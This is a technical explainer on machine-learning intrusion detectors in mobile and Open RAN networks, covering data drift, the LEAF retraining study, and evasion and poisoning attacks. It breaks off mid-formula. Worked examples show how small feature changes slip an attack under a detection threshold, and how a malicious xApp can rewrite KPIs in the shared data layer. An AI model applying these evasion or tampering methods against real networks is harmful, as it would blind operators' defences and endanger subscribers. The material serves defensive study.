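# Machine-learning intrusion detection in changing telecom networks: drift, evasion and poisoning

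## How learned intrusion detection works in a telecom network

An intrusion detection system (or detector) is software that watches network data and raises an alarm when the data show signs of an attack. Histories of the field usually begin with a 1980 technical report by James P. Anderson, who reasoned that someone working under a stolen identity would stand out by using the system at odd hours, unusually often or for unusual amounts of data. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, traces two families of detector back to that period, one that looks for behaviour defined in advance as undesirable and one that flags whatever is unusual. The trade-off between them has changed little since. According to *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026), detectors that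 match traffic against signatures of known attacks are precise but miss new variants, while detectors that model normal behaviour can catch new attacks but raise more false alarms.

Both families can use machine learning, in which a training program derives the rule from examples instead of an engineer writing it. This appeals to telecom operators because a mobile network produces far more data than any team could read. But the network's traffic, layout and software change all the time, so a rule derived from last year's data becomes outdated and the operator has to update the detector with newer data. Anyone who can influence those data, or the data that the finished detector analyzes, can influence its verdicts.

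### The network and its controllers

A phone, or any other device with a subscription, connects by radio to a base station. The base stations make up the radio access network (RAN) and forward traffic to the core network, which authenticates, tracks and bills subscribers and passes their data on to the internet. Apruzzese, Vladimirov and colleagues (2022) stress in *Wild Networks* that in most cases a device needs only a valid subscription to get in, so an attacker can be a customer.

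The fifth generation of mobile networks (5G) adds slices, which are shares of the network's resources that the operator sets aside in software for one group of services. For example, video streaming and a medical service can have separate slices because their requirements differ. Streaming needs a lot of bandwidth but still works if some packets are lost, while a medical service may need little bandwidth but must not lose information.

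In a traditional radio network, one manufacturer supplies the base station as a closed product, and the data it generates stay inside. Open RAN (O-RAN) splits the base station into parts that an operator can buy from different suppliers, because the O-RAN Alliance, the industry body behind the design, specifies open interfaces between them. The *O-RAN Architecture Description*, in the 2026 edition from the European standards institute ETSI, divides the base station into a radio unit, a distributed unit and a central unit. The radio unit handles the radio signal, the distributed unit schedules radio transmissions, among other things, and the central unit handles connections, with separate halves for signalling and user data.

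The design also adds two controllers, each called a RAN intelligent controller (RIC), on which third-party software can run. An application on the fast controller goes by the name xApp, one on the slow controller by the name rApp. Control thus happens on three time scales:

| Where | Time for one loop | What runs there | Typical task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the base station | can be under 10 milliseconds | built-in functions | radio scheduling |
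| Fast controller (near-real-time RIC) | 10 milliseconds to 1 second | xApps | detecting interference |
| Slow controller (non-real-time RIC) | more than 1 second, often minutes or hours | rApps | saving power, setting policy |

The fast controller collects measurements for single phones or whole cells (a cell is the area that one set of antennas serves) and can monitor or override functions of the base station. It receives policies and additional information from the slow controller, which also manages machine-learning models. If the fast controller fails, ETSI requires the base station to keep serving phones, possibly with poorer optimisation. However, a controller that has been misled but is still running can still override the base station's functions.

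Several xApps may need the same measurements, so the fast controller keeps information about the radio network in a shared database. *xDevSM* (2026) describes this database, the shared data layer, along with the controller's messaging system and its tools for settling conflicts between xApps that manage the same resources. The O-RAN Software Community's *Shared Data Layer (SDL)* documentation describes the layer as a light, fast interface for storing and sharing any data. A typical use is to store an application's working state there instead of in its own memory. This suits the community's reference version of the fast controller, which, according to *Understanding O-RAN* (2022), consists of many small services on a computing cluster. However, if one xApp can write a value that another reads, a detector's input is only as trustworthy as the least trustworthy application with write access.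 Open RAN's security requirements call for authentication before an xApp gets access, but authentication does not ensure that the data it writes are accurate.

### What a detector reads

Much of the research uses flow records. A flow record summarises one connection by its duration, its protocol, and the number of packets and bytes sent each way. It leaves out the content, so it can still be used when traffic is encrypted. *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2025) uses 5G-NIDD, a dataset of 1.2 million labelled flows, each described by 92 numbers called features. The attacks in the dataset are floods, which exhaust a server with traffic, and port scans, which probe a machine for open services.

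Detectors can also use signalling messages, which phones and network equipment exchange to set up connections, prove identities and hand a moving phone from one cell to the next. A second dataset in the same study describes 4G and 5G signalling with 478 features. It covers attacks that flow records would not reveal, such as forged rejections that push a phone down to weaker network capabilities and the use of measurement reports to locate a subscriber. A third dataset covers the protocol that one core network function uses to control how another forwards subscribers' packets. A flood of deletion requests over this protocol cuts phones off from their data sessions.

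The network also measures its own performance with key performance indicators (KPIs), including throughput, packet loss, received signal strength and the ratio of signal to interference and noise. These KPIs and other reports from the equipment form the telemetry that streams to the controllers. Finally, a detector can work directly on the radio spectrum. A model built for image recognition can learn to find a jammer in a spectrogram, which is a picture of signal power by frequency and time. In *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of a jamming detector, one using KPIs and the other using spectrograms.

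### Classifiers and anomaly detectors

A classifier learns from flow records that someone has labelled as attacks or as harmless. The training program adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani used XGBoost, a method that builds decision trees one after another. Each tree is a series of threshold tests on the features, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Their model combined 100 trees, each at most ten tests deep. To detect a flood, a tree might first test whether the sender transmits more than a certain number of packets per second, and then whether it receives any reply. A high rate with no reply would indicate an attack. This kind of classifier does well on attacks that resemble its training examples, but whether it classifies anything else correctly is largely a matter of chance.

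An anomaly detector needs no examples of attacks. It learns what normal data look like and flags what departs from them. A common type is the autoencoder, a neural network with a narrow middle. One half, E, compresses the input x into a few numbers, and the other half, D, rebuilds the input from them. Training on normal data keeps the rebuilding error small for normal data, so the error itself can serve as the anomaly score:

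s(x) = ‖x − D(E(x))‖²

The detector raises an alarm when s(x) exceeds a threshold. Suppose a cell reports two KPIs, the number of connected phones and the throughput, both on a scale from 0 to 1. In normal weeks they rise and fall together, so the autoencoder can compress both into their average and return that average for each. A reading of (0.60, 0.55) comes back as (0.575, 0.575), with an error of 0.00125. A reading of (0.90, 0.10) comes back as (0.50, 0.50), with an error of 0.32. Each value in the second reading is ordinary on its own, since the cell is full at noon and throughput is low at night, but the combination is strange. The cause could just as well be a damaged cable behind the base station as a jammer, and the autoencoder cannot distinguish the two.

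### Error rates and rare attacks

The false-negative rate is the share of attacks that a detector misses, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that it flags. Changing the detection threshold to lower one rate usually raises the other. This trade-off is hard to manage when normal and abnormal measurements overlap, as they did in the radio links examined in *A Representation Learning Approach to Feature Drift Detection in Wireless Networks* (Tziouvaras, Bertalanič and colleagues, 2025). Signal strengths ranged from −92 to −58 dBm on normal links and from −95 to −60 dBm on links with artificially inserted faults (dBm is decibels relative to one milliwatt, so a lower number means a weaker signal). These ranges overlap so much that no threshold on signal strength alone can separate the two groups.

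Both rates can look excellent while the detector is close to useless. Take a network with 10 million flows a day, 100 of them malicious, and a detector that catches 99% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless flows. It finds 99 of the 100 attacks. It also flags 1% of 9,999,900 harmless flows, which comes to about 100,000 false alarms. The chance that a given alarm is real follows from Bayes' theorem:

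P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) · P(attack) / P(alarm) = 99 / (99 + 99,999) ≈ 0.1%

At one minute per alarm, reviewing a day's alarms would take more than 200 eight-hour shifts. Catching the hundredth attack as well would barely help. The false-positive rate matters most, and it would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000 for even half the alarms to be real.

Axelsson made this argument with a much smaller installation, which had one million log records and two intrusions a day, with each intrusion leaving ten records. With perfect detection and one false alarm per 100,000 records, two thirds of alarms would be genuine. Lowering the detection rate to 70% would reduce that share only to 58%. With one false alarm per 1,000 records, the share would be about 2% even with perfect detection, and he thought nobody would respond to the alarms. He doubted that any detector could keep false alarms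 to 1 in 100,000 records and still catch at least half of all intrusions.

He said himself that his frequencies were assumptions, but measurements from a working security operations centre, where analysts handle an organisation's alerts, have since pointed the same way. Yang, Chen and colleagues collected the centre's alerts for *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) gives their counts as between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or about two to thirteen a day, were true attacks. Another 27% were attempts that compromised nothing. The largest category it lists, 49%, was alerts that matched their rule correctly but had a legitimate business explanation, so more accurate matching would not have removed them.

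Laboratory datasets hide this problem because they contain so many attacks. In 5G-NIDD, attacks outnumber harmless flows. The test portion that Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani used has 95,833 harmless flows and 147,341 malicious ones. On these data, the detector from the example above, with the same two error rates, would raise about 958 false alarms and correctly flag nearly 146,000 malicious flows, so more than 99% of its alarms would be genuine. In the signalling dataset, about 96% of the training examples are attacks. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani acknowledge that such datasets contain far more attacks than real traffic does. This did little harm to their study, which was about explaining alerts rather than producing them, but a high score on such data is weak evidence that a detector would work at an operator.

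### What changes in the network, and what drift means

The load on each cell changes through the day and the week as subscribers move. A new base station takes over phones from neighbouring stations, so their KPIs shift even though those stations have not been altered. Software upgrades alter the timing and content of signalling, sometimes overnight across a whole region. Slices are created and removed as the services that use them start and end. New applications bring flow patterns that no training set contains. The data can also change for reasons outside the network. Tziouvaras and colleagues mention the case in which the team collecting the data recalibrates its instruments without telling the team running the model.

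Drift is the general name for a change over time in the data, or in the relation between data and correct answer, that makes a trained model less accurate. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, define it by probabilities and do not require a loss of accuracy. Write X for the features of an event and y for its true label, attack or harmless. Drift occurs at time t if

P<sub>t</sub>(X, y) ≠ P<sub>t+1</sub>(X, y)

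Since P(X, y) = P(X) · P(y | X), the change can sit in either factor or in both.

When only P(X) changes, the mix of traffic changes but the correct label for any given set of features stays the same. For example, a popular new game may add many flows of small packets without changing which features indicate a flood. When P(y | X) changes, the same features call for a different label. Short, regular connections to many machines may have reliably indicated a scan until an upgrade introduced a monitoring tool that connects in the same way. The two changes often occur together, because an upgrade that changes what a pattern indicates usually also changes how often it occurs.

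Lu and colleagues call a change in P(X) alone virtual drift, because the correct boundary between the classes does not move. Virtual drift can still make a model less accurate, because the model has learned only an approximation of that boundary, which may be poor in regions where it had few examples. Tziouvaras and colleagues studied a model that infers the position of a Bluetooth transmitter in a park from its signal strength at 25 receivers. For one receiver and one transmitter position, the strengths lay between −102 and −78 dBm in winter and between −108 and −82 dBm in spring, when leaves weakened the signal. The model trained on the older data was less accurate on the new data. An anomaly detector is even more exposed to virtual drift because it models P(X) itself. If a new application accounted for 1% of the 10 million daily flows and the detector flagged all of that application's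 flows as unfamiliar, the number of false alarms would roughly double.

Drift also varies in how it unfolds over time. It can be sudden, as with an upgrade; incremental, passing through intermediate states, as when a suburb grows; or gradual, with old and new patterns alternating until the new one prevails. It can also recur, as when leaves return each spring, and it may then help to keep an old model and reuse it. Four years of measurements from a US carrier show what such changes look like at the scale of a real network.

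An operator can monitor P(X), the distribution of the features, directly from incoming traffic. Monitoring P(y | X), the probability of each label given the features, is harder because new data arrive without labels, and someone has to investigate an event to label it. An operator may therefore see that the traffic has changed long before learning whether the detector's classifications are still correct.

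### Evasion and poisoning

Drift is unintentional, but an attacker can cause similar failures on purpose. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST (2025)) sorts them by the stage at which they occur.

Evasion strikes a model that has finished training. The attacker alters the input so that the model gives a wrong answer. For a model f and an input x, the task is to find a change δ such that

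f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change and ε is the largest size allowed. The measure may be the ordinary length of δ or the largest change to any single feature. In a targeted attack the condition is stricter: f(x + δ) must equal one particular wrong answer.

Suppose a simple detector scores each flow as 2 × rate + 1 × duration, in suitable units, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds 3. An attack with rate 1.4 and duration 0.4 scores 3.2 and triggers the alarm. If the attacker lowers both features by 0.1, the score falls to 2.9 and the detector misses the attack, though it has barely changed. A neural network computes a more complicated score, but an attacker who can calculate how that score responds to each feature (its gradient) can use the same method. An attacker can also change harmless events so that they look like attacks, which overwhelms analysts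 with false alarms.

The limit ε comes from research on images, where a small δ ensures that a person still sees the same picture. People don't judge flow records by eye, so in network data the limit loosely stands for the requirement that the change keep the input plausible and the attack effective.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker inserts or modifies some of the training data so that the model makes errors that suit the attacker. The aim may be to make the model less accurate in general, to make it wrong about a few chosen cases, or to plant a backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally until an input contains a certain pattern. The attacker sometimes controls the labels too, and sometimes manipulates only the examples and leaves the labels correct. According to NIST, the earliest poisoning attacks were in 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms. A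 detector trained once on data from a closed laboratory gives attackers little opportunity to poison it, but one that keeps learning from live traffic, as drift seems to require, gives them a new opportunity at every update.

Papers do not always distinguish evasion from poisoning. Gajjar and colleagues call their attack evasion but also describe it as "data poisoning via inference data access", because a malicious application writes false values into a database. The attacked model has already been trained and does not learn from those values, so the attack is evasion under NIST's classification.

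### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its structure and training data. This is seldom realistic, but it shows how a detector performs in the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows at most the model's inputs and outputs. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge of the model, such as which features the detector uses but not how it weighs them.

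An attacker who does not know a model's internals can often still evade it. The attacker can train a surrogate model to imitate the target, using pairs of inputs and outputs from the target. Because the attacker has full access to the surrogate, they can run a white-box attack on it, and the resulting inputs often fool the target too. The usual explanation is that models trained for the same task learn similar decision boundaries. Other black-box methods query the target directly without a surrogate, and according to NIST, recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

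Attackers may not have even black-box access to a model in a telecom network. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical kind because they use interfaces provided for normal use. This fits a cloud service that answers anyone's queries, but Apruzzese and colleagues argue that in a 5G network the model's output may be visible only from inside, so a black-box attack would first require a break-in. They propose a weaker attacker who sees nothing beyond their own phone but can still send traffic that a model in the network will process. Their objection is weaker for Open RAN, where third-party xApps run inside the network by design.

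Real attackers may not use optimisation at all. According to NIST, researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 in which someone had evidently used cropping, masking or blurring to evade it. The more elaborate optimisation methods show that such attacks are possible but provide little evidence of how common they are.

Adversarial training is among the few defences that have held up. The training program generates manipulated examples, attaches the correct labels and trains the model on them. In the standard formulation it looks for model parameters θ that solve

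min<sub>θ</sub> E<sub>(x, y)</sub> [ max<sub>‖δ‖ ≤ ε</sub> L(f<sub>θ</sub>(x + δ), y) ]

where L measures the error. The inner part finds the most damaging change within the limit, and the outer part fits the model so that even this change does little harm. Finding those changes again and again makes training expensive. The model also tends to become less accurate on ordinary data, and for a detector that is a serious cost. In the network with 10 million flows, a rise in the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.1% adds 10,000 false alarms a day. Apruzzese and colleagues add that the defender has to foresee the form of the manipulation. No mathematical guarantee covers the machine-learning methods in wide use, and defences that looked sound have repeatedly fallen to attacks designed with them in mind; one group of researchers got past 13.

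### Features and real packets

All these formulas add δ to the features. An attacker outside the network has no access to the features. The attacker sends packets, and the operator's software computes the features from them. Apruzzese and colleagues write F<sub>x</sub> for the features of some traffic x and M for the model, and distinguish two kinds of success:

M(F<sub>x</sub> + δ) ≠ M(F<sub>x</sub>), a change to the computed features

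M(F<sub>x+δ</sub>) ≠ M(F<sub>x</sub>), a change to the traffic itself

A success of the first kind need not correspond to any traffic that could exist. Flow features depend on one another. In 5G-NIDD, total bytes are the sum of the bytes from the source and the bytes from the destination, and the total load adds up in the same way. Take an invented flow of two seconds in which the source sends ten packets:

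| Feature | Original flow | Change to one feature | 1,000 extra bytes really sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes from source | 6,000 | 6,000 | 7,000 |
| Bytes from destination | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Total bytes | 10,000 | 9,000 | 11,000 |
| Mean packet size, source | 600 | 600 | 700 |
| Source load (bits per second) | 24,000 | 24,000 | 28,000 |
| Total load (bits per second) | 40,000 | 40,000 | 44,000 |

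An algorithm that treats the features as independent may find that lowering total bytes to 9,000 prevents the alarm. No packets can produce the values in the third column, because 6,000 and 4,000 bytes add up to 10,000, not 9,000. The values in the last column are possible, but they change five features at once, and some of those changes may raise the score again. The attacker cannot control other values, such as the bytes from the destination, which depend on how the victim's machine replies. The altered traffic must also still carry out the attack, and a flood slowed enough to avoid detection may no longer do any damage.

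Researchers have built attacks that respect the dependencies between traffic features, either by writing them down or by learning them from data. NIST describes two of these studies, both applied to network traffic. Both studies found that attack methods from image recognition do not transfer easily, because they produce inputs that cannot occur. An evasion rate obtained by altering a table of flow features is therefore an upper estimate of what an outsider could achieve, and it may be much too high.

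Inside an Open RAN controller, an attacker who controls an xApp with write permission can change the detector's input features directly. The KPIs are stored as plain numbers in the shared data layer, so the xApp can alter them without sending any packets. Checking that stored totals still match their parts would expose careless tampering, but it would not stop an attacker who adjusts the parts as well.

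## Four years of drift in a US carrier's network

Most researchers who build models to predict key performance indicators (KPIs) train and test them only once, according to the survey *AI-Based KPI Prediction Methods in Future 6G Networks* (2026). In *LEAF* (2023), Liu, Bronzino and colleagues instead followed such models through more than four years of data from a large US cellular network. The group came from Verizon, the University of Chicago and two other universities. Their models forecast KPIs for capacity planning and do not detect intrusions, but the study is relevant because many intrusion detectors read the same kind of data from equipment that changes in the same ways.

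### The data and the forecasts

Liu and colleagues used daily records from 4G base stations in and around one large city, from 1 January 2018 to 28 March 2022. Each record holds 224 KPIs for one base station. A fixed dataset follows the same 412 stations throughout, which excludes the effect of new sites. A second dataset includes the stations that the carrier added and grows to 898 stations.

The researchers forecast six KPIs 180 days ahead, because an operator needs at least that long to plan and build extra capacity. The six were the volume of data sent to phones, the peak number of active users, throughput, successful connection set-ups, the rate of dropped calls, and the share of call time lost to gaps between voice packets. The researchers trained a separate model for each KPI and tried several types of model, including CatBoost, which works much like XGBoost; Extra Trees, which averages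 many independent decision trees; nearest-neighbour models, which look up the most similar past cases; and LSTMs, which are neural networks for sequences.

The KPIs have very different scales, so Liu and colleagues divided the typical error by the range of the KPI:

NRMSE = √(mean of (forecast − actual)²) / (maximum − minimum)

They treat a value under 0.1 as good. To judge a method of updating, they compared the updated model M<sub>1</sub> with a static model M<sub>0</sub>, trained once on data from before July 2018 and never again:

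ΔNRMSE = (NRMSE(M<sub>1</sub>) − NRMSE(M<sub>0</sub>)) / NRMSE(M<sub>0</sub>) × 100%

A negative value means that updating helped.

### What drifted, and when

Sudden drift made the error in forecasting data volume jump in April 2020, when the COVID-19 lockdown began to affect the data. People at home used fixed broadband instead of the mobile network, so the models predicted too much traffic, mostly at busy base stations. The error returned to normal late in 2020, but gradual drift raised it again from March 2021 to a peak around January 2022.

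Errors for the other KPIs rose and fell at different times. Forecasts of peak users were poor from July to November 2019 because the carrier had lost some of the data. Errors for voice gaps spiked briefly throughout the period. The error for dropped calls fell and steadied after April 2020, just as the volume forecasts failed. An operator who monitored only one of these models would have misjudged the others.

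Liu and colleagues also name software upgrades, new equipment and changes in how the carrier defines its KPIs as causes of drift, but they do not trace any rise in error to a specific upgrade. Nobody had recorded when drift began or ended, so they checked their findings against obvious events, such as the lockdown and the missing data. The link to the lockdown is convincing, but the slow rise in error in 2021 has no comparable explanation.

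For any one KPI, the models' errors rose and fell at the same times, whichever algorithm the researchers used and whether they trained it on a week of data or several months. This points to the data as the cause of the drift, so an operator can't escape it by choosing a better algorithm. Models trained on two weeks of data did about as well as those trained on the longest window, and took one eighteenth of the time to train. The longest window can't have covered a full cycle of seasons, although the researchers call it one year, because their data begin in January 2018 and the window ended on 1 July that year.

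### Why regular retraining fell short

The usual remedy is to retrain on a schedule. Liu and colleagues tested five retraining intervals on the growing dataset, each time retraining CatBoost on the latest 14 days of data. The table gives the change in error relative to the static model.

| Interval | Retrainings | Data volume | Peak users | Throughput | Connections | Dropped calls | Voice gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
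| 7 days | 169 | −40% | −55% | −27% | −48% | +48% | −0.4% |
| 30 days | 39 | −31% | −44% | −21% | −40% | −0.8% | +3% |
| 90 days | 13 | −17% | −16% | −19% | −27% | +8% | +42% |
| 180 days | 6 | −12% | −0.3% | −15% | −19% | −4% | +76% |
| 365 days | 3 | −2% | −5% | −11% | −12% | −6% | +6% |

Retraining worked for four of the KPIs, and weekly retraining worked best. Liu and colleagues object to the resources it requires, though they do not say how much one retraining uses. Scheduled retraining often made the model worse for dropped calls and voice gaps. These two KPIs are extremely uneven: the standard deviation of dropped calls is about 2.5 times the mean, and that of voice gaps 8.5 times. A two-week window may contain a burst that will not recur, or no burst at all.

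Liu and colleagues give two more reasons. First, drift is irregular, so a scheduled retraining can come just before a change and miss it. Second, replacing all the old data discards examples that may become useful again, since conditions after a sudden change can resemble an earlier period more than the most recent one. They trained models on two-week windows from five dates between 2018 and 2020, and the later windows did not always produce better models.

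The figures for the uneven KPIs are less reliable than the table suggests. Liu and colleagues give a second set of results for the growing dataset, in which retraining every 90 days lowers the error for voice gaps by 3% instead of raising it by 42%. They do not explain the difference, and outsiders cannot check it because the project page still lists the dataset as coming "soon". However, the fixed dataset also supports the general finding, since monthly retraining of the LSTM raised its error for peak users by 37%. The large percentage increases for dropped calls and voice gaps started from small errors, so the absolute increases were modest.

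### How LEAF updates a model

Liu and colleagues built an alternative called LEAF (Local Error Approximation of Features). It uses only the model's training data, its forecasts and new measurements as they arrive, so it does not need access to the model's internals.

LEAF first monitors the daily error for a change. It compares recent errors with earlier ones by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which takes the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

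D = max<sub>e</sub> |F<sub>old</sub>(e) − F<sub>new</sub>(e)|

Here F(e) is the share of days on which the error was at most e. A large D indicates drift.

LEAF then searches for the features behind the error. It shuffles the values of one feature at a time and measures how much worse the forecasts become, which shows how much the model relies on that feature. It groups correlated features and keeps the most important one from each group. For each feature it keeps, it sorts the base stations' records into bins by the feature's value and computes the error in each bin.

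In early 2022, past volume was the main feature behind a drift in volume forecasts. When past volume was between 0.6 and 1.3 million megabytes, the error was more than ten times the error on the training data, which had no values above 1.5 million. The worst 5% of errors came mostly from suburban base stations, where people had changed their movements after the winter break. *Lightweight PID-Based Drift Mitigation for Cellular Traffic Forecasting* (2026) notes that drift can affect only certain cells while the network as a whole looks stable.

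In the last step, LEAF drops some of the old training examples and draws extra ones from the ranges where the error is high, including the newest data. For uneven KPIs, it concentrates more on those ranges. Liu and colleagues chose the thresholds to suit their own data and warn that other networks may need different ones.

The following results are for CatBoost on the fixed dataset, with the number of retrainings in brackets. "On alarm" means that the operator retrains on the latest data whenever the first step detects drift, and skips the other steps.

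| KPI | Every 30 days | Every 90 days | On alarm | LEAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data volume | −29.6% (39) | −19.8% (13) | −31.8% (27) | −32.7% (28) |
| Peak users | −44.9% (39) | −16.4% (13) | −35.1% (25) | −46.6% (35) |
| Dropped calls | +2.4% (39) | −5.4% (13) | −4.2% (17) | −3.6% (9) |
| Voice gaps | +3.4% (39) | −4.2% (13) | +44.6% (17) | −6.2% (19) |

The study's best-known number, 76.9% fewer retrainings, is for dropped calls, where LEAF retrained 9 times and the monthly schedule 39 times. LEAF improved on the static model by less than 4% there, and a quarterly schedule did slightly better with 13 retrainings. For peak users, LEAF needed only 10% fewer retrainings. For data volume, nearly all the benefit came from retraining at the right time, and choosing the training examples added less than one percentage point. That choice mattered much more for voice gaps, where retraining after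 an alarm without choosing the examples did serious harm.

The results support the claim that LEAF gets most of the accuracy of frequent retraining with far fewer retrainings, and that it is safer for KPIs that come in bursts. Liu and colleagues' conclusion that LEAF consistently outperforms periodic retraining is too strong. They compared it with monthly and quarterly schedules, but on the growing dataset weekly retraining had lower errors for volume, peak users and throughput than the best version of LEAF. LEAF also did poorly with the nearest-neighbour model, for which simpler schemes usually did better.

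Studies outside mobile networks disagree on whether to retrain after a drift alarm or on a fixed schedule. In *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025), which forecasts processor and memory use on company machines, retraining on alarm needed about half as many retrainings as a monthly schedule and improved accuracy for some machines. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) capped the number of retrainings and froze the model between them. A fixed schedule then beat alarms under both sudden and gradual drift, by up to 27 percentage points of accuracy on a stream of intrusion data. Alarms based on an error threshold used up most of their retrainings on noise before the drift began, and a statistical test on the errors missed gradual drift. Alarms did better than the schedule only when old conditions kept returning.

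### A 5G core with drift made on purpose

Liu and colleagues had to infer when drift happened, but Manias, Chouman and Shami (2022) caused it themselves in *A Model Drift Detection and Adaptation Framework for 5G Core Networks*. They ran a working prototype of a 5G core network with simulated phones that downloaded images from a server. At first, all the phones frequently requested very small images. Later the researchers added phones that requested medium-sized images less often, and then phones that rarely requested large images.

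An LSTM, trained on traffic from one phone of the original kind, predicted the length of the next packet from the lengths of the previous ten. The researchers calculated the mean and standard deviation of its squared errors under the original behaviour, and raised a drift alarm whenever the average error of a batch of ten was more than two standard deviations above that mean. Each alarm started another 25 passes of training on the batches that had caused alarms. A variant also trained on the five batches after each alarm.

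Without adaptation, almost every batch from the phones with medium-sized images set off an alarm. Adaptation cut these alarms by 81%, or 84% in the variant. For the phones with large images, whose behaviour differed most from the original, it cut alarms by only 32% and 35%, so most of them remained. The experiment collected only 16 minutes of data from one artificial application, so it provides little evidence of how fast a real core network drifts. Adapting the model to whatever sets off the alarms also creates a security problem. If the new phones had been part of an attack, the procedure would have trained the model to treat the attack as normal.

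### Which findings apply to intrusion detectors

The carrier's results apply most directly to anomaly detectors that work by forecasting. *CESNET-TimeSeries26* (Koumar, Hynek and colleagues, 2026) describes a large family of these detectors, which raise an alarm when a measurement differs from its forecast by more than a threshold. They raise more false alarms when their forecasts get worse.

Suppose a detector checks one KPI per day at each of 898 base stations and raises an alarm when the forecast is off by more than 0.2 of the KPI's range. If the forecast errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05 of that range, the detector will raise one false alarm about every 18 days. If drift triples the standard deviation to 0.15, it will raise about 160 false alarms a day.

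The carrier study is a limited guide to how quickly this would happen. Liu and colleagues forecast 180 days ahead, which they say made drift harder to deal with, while a security team compares today's traffic with a forecast from an hour or a day ago. Koumar and colleagues offer a better guide, using 995 days of traffic from the Czech research network. Without retraining, their forecaster's error, measured as a percentage, rose by about 11.3 points per quarter, from which they infer that an operator should retrain every two to three months. They also found that a model can use the yearly cycle only if its training data cover a full year, which is a reason not to copy the carrier study's two-week window.

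Drift seems to affect many kinds of detector, as it does other models, though the evidence comes from other networks. In *AnoShift*, Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues (2022) trained several types of anomaly detector on traffic that Kyoto University recorded between 2006 and 2010 at its honeypots, decoy machines set up to attract attackers. The detectors did worse on data from 2011 to 2013, and all of them did worse than random guessing on data from 2014 and 2015. By then, attacks had come to resemble the normal traffic of the training years. Honeypots receive far more attacks than a carrier does, so the decline may not be the same size in a carrier's network. Classifiers can degrade much faster. *DataZoo* (2023) cites a performance drop of up to 14% between the second and third weeks of a dataset from a live network, for models that identify types of encrypted traffic.

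Attackers change their methods to avoid detection. KPI forecasts provide no evidence about the drift this causes, because subscribers do not change their habits to defeat a capacity forecast. *DRIFT* (2026) covers detectors of the domain names that malware generates by algorithm to reach its operators. Models trained on data from 2017 missed a substantial share of the names that appeared in later years. Models trained on data from 2023 started with low error rates but deteriorated within one or two years.

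LEAF's method of choosing training examples is also risky for an intrusion detector. LEAF adds training data where the model errs most, which makes sense if the errors come from suburban commuters' traffic, but a detector's errors may come from an attacker's traffic.

The greatest difference between forecasting and intrusion detection is in the labels. The network eventually measures the KPI that a forecasting model predicted, so no one has to label the data. LEAF's first step needs that measurement to compute the model's error, but an intrusion detector has no equivalent label for new events. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested LEAF only on fully labelled data.

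### Noticing drift without labels

In 2025, Tziouvaras and colleagues, whose measurements of Bluetooth signals in winter and spring illustrated drift earlier, proposed a method called ALERT that is meant to remove this dependence. It trains a small neural network on the old, labelled data and passes both old and new data through it. Two statistical tests compare the two sets, using both the raw data and the neural network's internal values, and a large difference is a reason to retrain. On the Bluetooth data, ALERT detected drift in 9 of the 10 batches that had it and raised one false alarm on the 20 batches without it. The best of ten standard tests detected 8 but raised 10 false alarms.

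Tziouvaras, Fortuna and colleagues (2025), in *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications*, tested two further methods on the Bluetooth data and on the radio links with artificial faults mentioned earlier. In one of them, called CFPT, the deployed model labels the new data itself, and the method keeps only the labels in which the model has at least 90% confidence. A second model learns the old data for n = 5 rounds and then continues on the newly labelled data for another five. The drift score is the average difference in its accuracy between matching rounds:

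U = (1/n) Σ |F<sub>i</sub><sup>old</sup> − F<sub>i</sub><sup>new</sup>|

F is the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases found. If U exceeds 0.5, the method recommends retraining. On the radio links, CFPT classified all eight batches correctly, five with drift and three without. On the Bluetooth data, it found 8 of 10 cases of drift and the other method, TabAutoDrift, found 9, both without false alarms. On the radio links, TabAutoDrift only equalled two classical tests.

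The radio links are the closer parallel to intrusion detection because their drift came from fault types the deployed model had never seen, just as a detector meets new kinds of attack. But there were only eight batches, and the unfamiliar faults made up 15% to 30% of each batch with drift. Attacks in real traffic are usually so rare that a new one would hardly alter the overall distribution, so these methods would probably miss it. They are better suited to detecting changes in ordinary traffic. The researchers note that they tested only drift from new classes, not a slow change in familiar ones.

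A compromise is to use only a few labels. *Time to Retrain?* (Pham, Premkumar and colleagues, 2024), a joint project of Concordia University and the equipment maker Ericsson, tested a drift monitor of this kind on a company's internal data. The monitor needed 99% fewer labels than the best earlier method of its type, and its alarms were more often correct.

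## Updating a detector without making it worse

A drift alarm shows that traffic has changed, but not that a retrained detector would do better than the one in service. An update has five steps: noticing drift, obtaining labels, training a candidate, comparing it with the model in service, and deciding which to keep. Some systems skip the comparison. In *Context-Aware Web Attack Detection in Open-Source SIEM Systems* (2026), analysts label events and the software checks its accuracy against those labels every day. If accuracy falls below 90%, it trains new models and puts them straight into service. This is risky because analysts get no alarm for the attacks that a worse detector misses.

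### Noticing drift

Zha, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Latent Manifold*, built a detector called DriftXpert that looks for drift without labels. It is a small neural network that condenses 50 flow features into 32 internal values and classifies the flow from those. A clustering algorithm sorts the internal values of old traffic into five groups, each around a centre. For every flow, DriftXpert then measures the squared distance D to the centre of its group and sets a limit from the old traffic:

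CI = mean(D) + α · standard deviation(D)

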